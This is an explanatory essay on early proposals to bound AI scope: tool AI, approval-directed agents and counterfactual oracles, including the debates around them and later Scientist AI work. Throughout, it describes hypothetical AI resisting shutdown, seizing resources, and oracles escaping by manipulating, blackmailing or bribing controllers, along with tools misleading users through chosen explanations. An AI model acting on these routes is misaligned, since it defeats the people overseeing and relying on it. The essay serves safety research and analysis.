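# Tool AI, approval-directed agents and counterfactual oracles: early proposals to make AI safe by bounding its scope

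## The argument that bounded designs were meant to answer

Tool AI, the approval-directed agent and the counterfactual oracle are three proposals from 2011 to 2018 for making a very capable artificial intelligence safe by limiting what it does or what its reward depends on. A tool AI works out which action would score best and displays it without carrying it out. An approval-directed agent has a human overseer and takes whichever action it predicts the overseer would rate highest after thinking it over. A counterfactual oracle answers questions and earns reward only in the rare cases where nobody reads the answer.

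These designs were appealing because nobody would first have to give the machine the right long-term goals. Between 2008 and 2012, several researchers had argued that a capable machine would nearly always be dangerous if its designers got its goal slightly wrong. Their reasoning, the power-seeking argument, is that almost any long-term goal gives a capable agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. An agent here is a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal and then carries them out.

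### The power-seeking argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk from March 2008, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess, and which has no fear of death or love of power. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it rates any action that lets this happen very low and will act to prevent it. Space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it has reason to acquire them, and nothing in its goal counts against hurting whoever had them before. A better algorithm would improve its play "forever", so it has reason to put great effort into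 improving itself. A change to its goal would spoil its play for just as long, so it also has reason to protect that goal.

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the self-protection step to a single conditional about chess and off switches. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could understand it and explain it to friends.

Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world. Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the text that set out tool AI, objected that this definition assumes what is in dispute, namely that an advanced AI will have goals at all. Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to end up with a consistent utility function, a single scale that ranks every outcome, because inconsistency wastes resources. A system that prefers Memphis to New York,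 New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and other agents can exploit it. This step is weaker than the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, discussed the related case of incoherent probabilities and pointed out that they may do little harm to an agent that has no clever bookmaker to fear. But the chess robot has a reason to stay switched on as long as it has a goal and some future in which to pursue it, even if its preferences are not perfectly consistent.

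Bostrom stated that condition explicitly. His argument for self-preservation assumes an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Such an agent can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist, so it has reason to survive even if it places no value on survival itself. He generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

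Bostrom considered two small goals and thought neither was small enough to avoid the problem. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips can keep checking that it has made exactly 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent will keep acquiring resources for more checks if doing so sacrifices nothing that matters to it and it has nothing better to do. An agent that cares only about one small region of space, such as its home planet, still has reason to use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build computers and defences. The first goal limits quantity and the second limits place, but neither limits time, and the open-ended future is what makes the checking and fortifying worthwhile.

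A recent theorem makes the dependence easier to see. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a version from Elliott Thornley's 2024 work, in which an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are not circular, that it prefers higher chances of better prospects, and that it cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. If the agent prefers some prospect it expects with the button unpressed to some prospect it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably prevent the pressing. With the opposite preference, it will reliably press the button itself. The theorem does not cover an agent for which the two prospects are equally good, such as one whose goal ends before the shutdown takes effect. The assumption about tampering also means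 that the agent loses nothing by preventing the pressing. Where control takes time and effort to gain, the goal must also extend far enough for the benefits of control to make up for them.

Omohundro himself had proposed a time limit. Bayesian Investor Blog (2008), reporting on one of his talks, describes a utility function that included the AI shutting itself off after a set period. Carl Shulman found a flaw in the proposal, which involved the small chance that physics is not what it appears to be. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so a nearly impossible outcome can still determine its choice if enough value is at stake. According to the blog, this was one of the insights that led Omohundro to largely stop trying to build intelligent software. In reinforcement learning, designers can limit time without writing a deadline into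 the goal, by not counting rewards after a set time.

### Reward, episodes and horizons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to get larger rewards. The sum of the rewards over a run is the return. An episode is a bounded run of steps. When it ends, the training program totals the reward and starts the next run afresh. A system's horizon is how far into the future it optimises. If a system maximises only the return of its current episode, its horizon is the rest of that episode. A myopic system has a short horizon, at the extreme a single step.

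Suppose a system earns 1 per step for doing its task. It could instead spend 5 steps gaining control of its surroundings, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn 3 per step for the rest of the episode. Over an episode of H steps, with H at least 5, the returns are:

- doing the task: H
- gaining control first: 3(H − 5)

Control gives the larger return when 3(H − 5) > H, or H > 7.5, which means an episode of at least 8 whole steps. At 7 steps, the task returns 7 and control returns 6. At 8 steps, they return 8 and 9, and at 100 steps, 100 and 285. The system is no more capable or ill-intentioned at 8 steps than at 7. Its incentive to gain control depends on the length of the episode, so a short enough horizon removes it.

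More generally, if gaining control takes c steps and multiplies the later reward by m, it increases the total reward when H is greater than mc/(m − 1). As m grows, this threshold falls towards c but never below it, so an episode no longer than the time it takes to gain control is safe however large m is. But c depends on the system's abilities, so an episode length that is safe for one system may be too long for a more capable successor. If the successor needs only 1 step to gain control and the reward still triples, an episode of 2 steps is already too long.

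Discounting is a softer way to shorten a horizon. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ at 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value. If the run in the example never ends, gaining control is worth 3γ⁵ times as much as doing the task, so it is worthwhile only when γ is above roughly 0.80. But discounting penalises the delay between an action and its reward, not how late the action happens. An agent with γ at 0.9 has reason to seize control now, and if it has not done so after a thousand steps, it will have the same reason then. Bostrom made this point about an agent that expands through space. Discounting shrinks the present value of resources gained in the far future towards nothing, but it does the same to the resources spent on sending the probe that will fetch them, so expansion never stops being worthwhile. The end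 of an episode is a harder limit because it cuts off later rewards altogether, and in the example seizing control is no longer worthwhile with seven steps left.

All of this assumes that the system ignores reward after the episode ends. A designer can make the training program reset the total reward every seven steps, but this determines how the program adds up reward, not necessarily what the trained system will pursue. According to a later argument, the episodic-training objection, such a system can be expected to pursue reward within the episode and not to acquire the long-range goals that make power useful.

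Reward is a number that some mechanism records, and a system may also be able to raise that number without doing its task. Omohundro gave the example of a chess robot built to maximize its register of wins, which could increment the register without playing chess. So it matters which events in the world affect the reward, as well as how many steps of reward the system adds up.

### Oracles before tool AI

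A more familiar idea than limiting time was to limit action by building a machine that only answers questions, usually called an oracle. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) in reply to people who kept reinventing this idea. He was working on what he called Friendly AI, an AI that cares about the consequences people care about. People proposing oracles hoped to make this work unnecessary, since a machine that only answers questions would need no goals.

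He answered that it needs goals to decide how to think. Very few of the outputs a machine could produce are right answers to a hard question, so finding one takes powerful search. The goal of answering then creates subgoals, such as choosing efficient methods, acquiring information and improving the machine's own code. He thought people miss this because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing a goal. A naive oracle might fill the universe with tiny users who ask easy questions.

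Next, the proposers usually suggested keeping the machine in a sealed box. Yudkowsky replied that it could still get out through the people who talk to it, because humans are not secure systems. The designers could try to forbid any effect on the world except through answers, but computation itself moves electrons and spins disks, and these small disturbances can grow into large ones. If any such effect carries an infinite penalty, every option is infinitely bad and the rule gives the machine no way to choose. Yudkowsky did not rule out an oracle, but he concluded that specifying "only answer questions, in the way the programmers meant" was a large part of the Friendly AI problem, not a way around it.

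Yudkowsky's essay does not make clear that his objection depends partly on the machine's time horizon. The universe of tiny users follows if the machine maximises the number of questions it answers over a long future. A machine that optimises only the accuracy of its present answer has no use for future questioners, though it could still benefit from more data or computing power if it can get them before the answer is due. A short horizon therefore greatly weakens the objection but does not remove it.

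*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the oracle at greater length, defining it as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. The paper found considerable challenges even in that narrow design, including manipulation. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) drew on the earlier paper to list ways an oracle might get its controllers to release it: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly change the world in ways that eventually lead to its release. Karnofsky objected that the 2012 paper took the oracle to be an agent trapped in a box. On that assumption the danger does follow, because an answer is an action, and an agent chooses its actions for their effects.

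Armstrong and O'Rourke reduce the problem to a single choice, in which an oracle answers a question by picking one output from a set. They assume, pessimistically, that at least one output leads to escape, and that escape brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward picks that output. A shorter episode would not prevent this, because escape takes only one message. Limiting the system to one answer at a time gives no protection if the reward from escaping still counts towards that answer.

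### Three things a designer can bound

A designer who takes the power-seeking argument seriously can bound what the system may do, which events its reward depends on, or how far ahead it optimises. The three proposals differ in which of these they bound.

Tool AI bounds the program's actions by having it display the result of its calculation and then stop, so that people decide whether to act on it. This takes away the program's means of acting on any motive it might have but does not remove the motive, which is why much of the dispute over tool AI is about whether the program has one.

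The approval-directed agent does act, but it is limited in how far ahead it optimizes. It picks each action by how highly it expects the overseer to rate it, so later consequences matter only to the extent that the overseer would take them into account.

The counterfactual oracle design limits which events count toward the oracle's reward. Its horizon need not be short, and Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking for a company's stock price in three months' time. But the oracle's reward is zero whenever people read its answer, so it gains nothing by writing an answer to influence its readers.

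A design can also combine bounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, must choose its answer from a short list that its designers have judged safe in advance. They also require its reward to be episodic, covering only the next answer. Otherwise, the oracle could plan over many questions and give a series of individually safe answers that together lead to its escape.

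## Tool AI and the replies to it, 2011–2026

Tool AI, the earliest of the three proposals, came out of a charity evaluation. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and people kept asking him about the Singularity Institute, the charity where Yudkowsky worked on Friendly AI. In May and June 2011, Karnofsky argued about the Institute's ideas with one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn, by phone and then by email. Their published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), contains the most explicit version of the proposal. The best-known version is in Karnofsky's May 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute.

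Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make a powerful agent safe by giving it the right goal. He imagined the Institute switching on an AI after 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked a formal argument that the AI's goal was safe, and he put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. The argument might contain a mistake, its definition of safety might be wrong, or the AI might have a flawed model of the world that nobody noticed in time. He thought complex plans usually fail without feedback, so he wanted a design that would let people examine a plan before anyone carried it out.

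### A planner that stops at the report

On the phone, Karnofsky asked why designers could not build a computer that calculates how the world would look after each possible action and only reports the results. His model for this became Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The program plans routes far better than its users do, but it has no reason to trick them and it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought nearly all software worked this way or could easily be made to. Even Watson, the program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could display its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one.

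In the 2012 post he described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions with the same first step:

1. Calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D.
2. In a tool, summarise the calculation for the user, including the action, its likely intermediate results and other actions that score well. In an agent, carry out the action.

He had already written the idea as a short program in an email to Tallinn. Lightly simplified, it runs:

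```
goal = interpret(user_request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = goal(outcome)
    if score > best_score:
        best_score = score
        best_action = action
report(best_action)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes. Karnofsky thought this would require only a human-level understanding of what a speaker wants. The loop then goes through a fixed list of possible actions. For each one, `predict` uses a fixed data set, larger than any person could process, to work out what would happen if someone took that action, and the next line scores the outcome. The `if` lines keep whichever action has scored highest so far. The last line displays the highest-scoring action in an interface like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different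 assumptions. A programmer could turn the tool into an agent just by replacing `report` with an instruction to execute the action.

The program does maximise something, in that it compares stored numbers to find the highest score, but it doesn't choose what to display for its effect on the reader. Karnofsky therefore called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything, and saw no reason to expect its reports to be deceptive.

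The design limits execution and data but not time. The scoring rule can concern results a century away, and the highest-scoring plan can take decades to carry out. Given the earlier example of a 100-step run, a tool would display seizing control as the top plan. People are safe only if they read the plan, recognise what it involves and decline to follow it.

Karnofsky thought that only the `predict` function had to exceed the abilities of existing people and computers, and he asked Tallinn which function worried him. Tallinn also named `predict`. He worried that a powerful program might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to work out or check an answer, and he complained that every such problem had been hidden inside `predict`. Karnofsky replied that people routinely consider the consequences of an action without performing it. He saw `predict` as a formula, which a computer can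 evaluate without interfering with the world.

Tallinn also worried that someone could easily turn a tool into an agent by writing a trivial "master" program. The program could query the tool for the data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere, send that data, and repeat. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, and that a tool would be enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. But he regarded this as a danger from greedy or malicious people, who would have no use for research on Friendly AI.

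By the end of the exchange, Tallinn gave a probability below 10% to the whole scenario, which required that the first human-level AI be a tool, that its calculations have no side effects, and that nobody use it to build another kind of AI. Karnofsky answered that anyone can make a prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough conditions. He concluded that they disagreed mostly about how people would use such a system and very little about how software works.

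### The objections Karnofsky expected

In the 2012 post, Karnofsky answered three objections he had often heard. One was that advanced AI would come from a program rewriting its own source code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He doubted the first claim because evolution had shaped human prediction through millions of years of trial and error, which a computer could not easily repeat. A program able to improve on human prediction, he thought, would probably already be powerful enough to be very useful. He also doubted that the process had to produce an agent, since programmers could let a tool improve itself for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, then stop the process and take out a new tool.

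This shows that self-improvement need not go on forever, but not that the final program is still a tool. A limit on the number of rounds does not restrict what each round may change, so the programmers would have to check that the final version still calculates without acting. They may be unable to do so if they cannot understand the new code.

Another objection was that a tool might need more data to score its options, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data set as fixed, apart perhaps from a few simple pre-approved actions, such as queries to Google. If more data would help, the tool can report what to collect and why. As people gained experience, they could stop reviewing the kinds of requests that had proved harmless. This is a workable answer, but each review they drop turns a suggestion into an action, so the system would gradually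 become more of an agent.

The last objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky argued that a programmer in such a hurry would ignore ordinary caution and would not slow down to apply a theory of Friendly AI either. He saw the remedy as security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This was a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, whose research he was evaluating, but in making it he conceded that safe tools do not protect anyone from people who prefer agents.

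### Yudkowsky on search and prediction

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) argued that a tool would not be simple and would not make Friendly AI research unnecessary, since most of the problems inside a tool are the same as those inside an agent. He left open whether a tool might turn out to be the best design.

He began with the loop over all possible actions, noting that Google Maps does not check every route. A* search, a standard method for such problems, estimates the distance left on each partial route and explores the promising ones first. Faster variants guarantee only that the answer is within a known factor of the best. For general problems there may be no guarantee at all. Anyone can check exactly what a sequence of moves does to a Rubik's Cube, yet researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program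 that solves every position in 20 or fewer. So the plan that reaches the user depends on the shortcuts in the search as well as on the scoring rule.

The Rubik's Cube example also counts against Karnofsky's picture of `predict` as the human method running on better hardware. People found 20-move solutions by studying the structure of the problem, inventing a new algorithm and running it on a computer, not by thinking harder in the ordinary way. To do better than humanity at such problems, a tool would have to do original research and write its own programs.

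These points make a tool harder to build and rule out the program as Karnofsky wrote it. They also weaken his assurance that calculation is harmless, because a search that writes and runs new programs does much more than evaluate a formula. But they do not show that a selective search would tend to mislead the user.

Yudkowsky also disputed that tools are the natural form of software. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car applies stability control by itself, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Programmers put a person in the loop when the person's advice is worth the delay, which it often isn't.

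### The explaining step

Yudkowsky's most damaging argument concerned `report`. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Similarly, a tool might recommend a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but people may be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. After taking a dozen such answers on faith, users would want the tool to give them plans they can understand.

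The program then has to choose among possible explanations. To choose well, it needs a model of the user, a prediction of what the user would believe after reading each explanation, and some measure of how good the result is. The second step is now an optimisation over the user's beliefs, and displaying an explanation is an action that the program selects for its effect on the user.

A measure that makes this safe is hard to find. Yudkowsky took an example from the commenter Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool reports that the patient will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone at no cost and the report was true.

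The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose that 95% of patients who are told they will die do so, because they give up on treatment, while only 10% of those told they will recover die. A prediction of death is then right 95% of the time and a prediction of recovery 90% of the time. A program that picks the prediction more likely to be right will tell patients they will die. If its designers instead score its reports by how good the outcome is, the program may have an incentive to state falsehoods that lead people to do what it rates as good. If they score the reports by how happy the user is, Yudkowsky added, the program has an incentive to persuade people to take drugs.

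The example does not apply to Karnofsky's program as he wrote it, because that program scores actions and displays the winner by a fixed routine, without comparing reports by their effects. The problem arises when designers improve `report` so that people can follow plans they could not have understood unaided. Karnofsky's claim that neither step involves maximising therefore holds for driving directions, which a user can check against a map. It fails as a general claim about very capable tools, because the plans that most need a superhuman planner are often the ones that most need explaining. Designers could still build a safe but more modest tool by limiting it to plans that people can check themselves.

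A tool AI could also mislead people without following any strategy. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, credits Stuart Armstrong with the point that a summary may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present a suggestion as attractively as possible. Every plan has countless consequences, so any summary must omit most of them.

Yudkowsky made the same point below his reply, in a discussion with Karnofsky. He imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A tool that lacks the information that people value music may not list this effect. If it lists every effect, the user will never finish reading. When people ask about the effects of a plan, they mean the effects they care about, so even an honest summary requires a good deal of knowledge about human values.

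That discussion began when Karnofsky offered a more formal version of his idea. He started from AIXI, the mathematician Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent, and supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation to it. The program would compute the best policy, then use one fixed routine to print it in readable form and another to answer questions about its effects. People would adjust what the program maximises until the policy looked safe, then carry the policy out by other means.

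Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, by combining a vast range of possible programs, and nobody knows what the quantities inside those programs stand for. A designer can tell it to maximise some feature of its inputs but has no way to specify a goal about the outside world. Nobody knew how to specify such a goal even for a toy universe and a goal as simple as making a certain moving pattern, unless the designer built in the correct description of that universe beforehand. This is an obstacle to building the tool. The explaining problem also recurs, because AIXI's plans are bare sequences of outputs, and no fixed routine could put them into words without reasoning about what people understand.

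Karnofsky was not persuaded. He could not read a dump of Google Maps' internal calculations either, but its map let him understand what it recommended. Programmers had regularly solved such problems by building interfaces and testing their software, and he did not see why they would have to switch to proving it safe in advance. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He said that the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and would be much harder to interpret. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good interfaces for understanding it. Their underlying disagreement was about whether people would be able to inspect very capable AI the way they inspect ordinary software, and neither had direct evidence in 2012.

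Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* raised a different problem, which arises before the tool reports anything. As Gwern presents the argument, an intelligent tool contains planners that decide how to conduct the search. While planning how to plan, one of them may discover that acquiring resources would help, and act on it. Bostrom expected such "creative" plans to appear once the software was capable enough. This argument develops Tallinn's worry about `predict`, and if it is right, the bound on execution fails before the program reaches its last line.

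That can happen only if the search can affect the world outside the calculation and outside resources would help achieve the planner's objective. Fixing the data set and the computing time closes off the most obvious routes. A system that can write and run its own code, or reach the internet during its search, has much less protection.

### Karnofsky's change of mind

By 2016 Karnofsky had largely changed his mind, mainly, by his own account, because of how experts had behaved. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled his earlier guess that AI researchers had good unstated reasons to ignore the Institute's warnings, and that the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate. He then got to know more of these researchers and watched how they received Bostrom's book. In a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*,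 he added that he had seen no AI researcher make an argument like his, which made him think it less likely that the distinction mattered at all.

He also gave technical reasons. He had earlier thought it possible but unlikely that agents would be easier to build than tools, or that people would be unable to see how an algorithm reaches its answers. Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning changed his mind. Reinforcement learning seemed to offer a much quicker way to an effective agent than to an effective tool, and both techniques made the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to achieve. He now mostly agreed with Yudkowsky on the question they had left open.

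He wrote that the tool approach still had some potential but was more likely to prove infeasible than he had once thought. The silence of AI researchers is weak evidence about the idea, since by his own account most of them had not thought about such risks. The technical reasons are stronger evidence, but they concern whether people can build a tool with readable reasoning and leave open whether such a tool would be safer than an agent.

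### Whether agents outcompete tools

Gwern argued, partly on commercial grounds, that agents would outcompete even a perfectly safe tool. People want directions only as a means of reaching their destination. A tool leaves the last step to a person, who becomes the slowest part of the process as machines improve.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, puts a figure on this. If human review takes a fraction h of the total time, and the machine's share of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

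1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This cannot exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, no improvement in the algorithm can more than double the speed. The human's share of the delay also grows as the machine gets faster. A review that takes 10% of the total time today will take half of it once the machine's part runs nine times faster.

The person reviewing a tool's proposals may also stop being useful. Gwern described "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the machine and chose among its suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. A reviewer who can no longer judge the proposals causes delay without adding much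 safety, which weakens both the protection Karnofsky relied on and the tool's market value.

He also argued that agents learn better. He offered a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so it can match any tool when acting doesn't help and outperform it when acting does. He noted that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is worthwhile. The proof also compares agents and tools only by their performance at the task, so a small chance of disaster doesn't count against the agent unless the score includes it.

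His more interesting claim is that choosing actions makes a system better at prediction. A clinical trial that adapts to early results can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. A neural network can learn which parts of an image to focus its computation on, which examples to train on and when to consult outside sources.

This list includes both steps inside a network and contact with the outside world. Karnofsky's design allows a network to concentrate on one part of an image, because the network is not choosing that action for its effect on the world. The design conflicts with better learning only when that learning requires experiments, searches or other outside contact. Karnofsky wanted people to review those actions, so Gwern's learning argument applies to a smaller part of the proposal than its wording suggests.

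The commercial prediction has held up well. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observed that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on agents that plan and act across almost all human tasks. By 2026 the strongest models worked as agents, often on long tasks with little supervision, contrary to Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would be a tool by default.

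The evidence on learning is more mixed. Large language models first learn to predict a large body of existing text, which involves no action in the world and is close to learning from Karnofsky's fixed data set. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train them to pursue tasks. Much of what these models know therefore came from passive prediction, though companies found the later training worth adding.

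The same model can also serve as a tool or as an agent. A person can read its answer and stop there, or a program can prompt it for the next action, carry that out, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a model with no goal-directed training can work as an agent inside such a loop. Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution can be separate steps, and Tallinn was right to warn that a trivial program can join them.

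### Scientist AI

Some researchers nevertheless continued to look for ways to build powerful AI that is not an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually assume a mind like a rational agent's, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed understanding general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. The most developed recent proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

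Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency has three ingredients: intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some states of the world to others. Removing any one of them should prevent most loss-of-control risks. Karnofsky's tool restricts the range of actions. Scientist AI does too, since it can only output probabilities, but it is designed mainly to avoid goal-directedness. A classifier trained to give accurate probabilities has no preference between its categories unless its designers count one category twice as heavily.

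The system has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer Y is correct given a question X. The weight of each theory follows Bayes' rule:

weight of theory ∝ (probability of the data if the theory is true) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

A theory that takes 10 more bits to state than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight, and has to explain the data better to make up the difference. These starting weights, called the prior, combine with the data to give one correct probability for any question. A fully trained Scientist AI would therefore be unable to choose an answer that serves some other purpose, unlike a tool, which has to choose a plan and how to present it. Real training only approximates the correct probabilities, so there can be errors, which the authors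 expect to shrink with more computing power.

The system also has to avoid imitating the people whose writing it learns from. If a document contains a statement X, the training data record that someone wrote X. The system judges separately whether X is true by weighing possible causes of the statement, including the author's motives. It can then model liars and power-seekers without copying them.

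This avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection, because training rewards an explanation for helping to predict the data, not for its effect on the reader. It is a weaker reply to his examples of the chess move and the protein. The authors expect the theories to be readable, as scientific theories are, but accept that the inference machine's direct answers often won't be. Users could ask for increasingly detailed justifications, but would sometimes still have to take an answer on trust.

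Bengio and colleagues acknowledge Tallinn's problem. A user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back what happened. They propose that another copy of the system check each question and answer and block those that are too risky. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international agreements.

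The same kind of check gives them a reply to Gwern. Scientist AI doesn't have to replace agents if it can serve as a guardrail for them, estimating the harm a proposed action might cause and blocking the action if the estimate is too high. Companies could keep their agents and would only have to add the check. But the authors require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. If Gwern is right that agents learn better than systems that only predict, this requirement will become harder to meet as agents improve. The guardrail may remain capable enough if most of the relevant knowledge can come from passive prediction.

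The follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses how such a system could acquire goals during training. Its central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training, which may depend only on the prior and a fixed data set, and never on what happens after people use the predictions. Developers may not reward the predictor for good results in the world, or even choose between two trained versions by how well each performed after release. What happens after release can enter the data only for a later training run. Karnofsky also fixed the data set, but he did so to stop his tool from gathering information, whereas this requirement is meant to keep training from favouring predictors that influence events.

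The paper then bounds the probability that training nonetheless produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause serious harm even behind a guardrail. The bound is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, when predictors are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any group. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and the paper measures neither R nor C.

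The algebra is simple, so the case for safety depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. A predictor would have to underestimate danger repeatedly, in ways that fit together, and very few random patterns of error do that. The argument for a small C is that nothing in training rewards harmful effects, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Both arguments are plausible for plots that need sustained deception, but they give little assurance against harms that need only one large mistake. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes from the guarantee, along with misuse and the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. They also do not yet have an algorithm for separating claims from facts in the training data, only a list of requirements that one would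 have to meet.

The paper returns to the case of the patient to discuss predictions that affect their own truth. The predictor can work out what would happen after displaying each possible answer. If a patient who hears of a 95% risk of death has a 95% risk, and one who hears of 10% has a 10% risk, both answers are accurate, so the choice between them can't be based on accuracy. The paper leaves that choice to the surrounding software, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. This is better than a hidden preference inside the predictor, but someone still has to write down which true prediction people ought to hear, so a small part of the problem of specifying human values remains.

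Other researchers have started to build on the design. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that if Scientist AI is feasible, so is an "Engineer AI" that designs devices and supplies proofs that they are safe enough. Ordinary software could check the proofs, since verifying a proof is easier than finding one. This would help with designs people cannot evaluate by reading them, though a proof about a device is only as reliable as the model of the world it assumes. Karnofsky raised the same concern in 2012 about proofs that an AI's goal is safe.

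*AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a more limited role as one safeguard among several. In its example, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch. The predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and partly independent controls supplement its assessment.

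## Approval-directed agents, 2014–2016

Tool AI leaves every action to people. On 1 December 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent that would act by itself, but only in ways it expected a particular person to approve of. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, he observed that most AI safety work was about how to give goal-directed machines goals that people would like. He thought this had partly hidden the larger question of how to get behaviour that is both safe and useful. A machine might be able to behave that way without pursuing a goal at all.

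### Choosing the action with the highest predicted rating

The essay describes a person called Hugh, who is the overseer, and an agent called Arthur. To choose each action, Arthur does the following:

1. He goes through the actions open to him at that moment.
2. For each one, he estimates the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give it after considering it at length.
3. He takes the action with the highest expected rating, and then starts again with the next decision.

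Like Karnofsky's program for a tool, Arthur scores each action and selects the one with the highest score. But Arthur scores an action by predicting Hugh's opinion of it rather than its outcome, and carries out the selected action instead of only displaying it.

Hugh, the human overseer, does not have to rate actions himself. Christiano imagined a machine that could assign a probability to any English sentence. Arthur, the agent, could use it to predict what rating Hugh would give if he understood the situation, were asked "how good is action a?" and had a few hours to answer. Because this rating is hypothetical, the real Hugh can oversee many agents at once while he relaxes. The imagined Hugh can have powerful computers, assistants and far more time than any practical decision would allow.

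Hugh can also rate much smaller decisions. In a chess program, he could rate each choice about which line of play to explore next, and the final move would follow from those choices. If Arthur makes billions of small choices a second, and each one reflects hours of Hugh's thought, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

### Where the foresight sits

Judging outcomes is much harder for an overseer than judging actions. Christiano pointed out that judging outcomes properly would take someone able to evaluate the entire future of the universe. About a year later, in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he illustrated the difference with an AI that has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer, Hugh, would have to find out where the diamond is to judge the outcome, but to judge the choice he only has to know everything the AI knows and work out which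 box is more likely to contain the diamond, given that knowledge and how long the AI has to think. If the AI's evidence gives a 70% chance that the diamond is in box A, choosing A deserves the higher rating even if the diamond turns out to be in B.

Arthur himself looks only one action ahead, so what he might gain at step 50 doesn't affect his choice. He has no reason to begin the five-step seizure of control in the earlier example unless Hugh would rate its first step highly.

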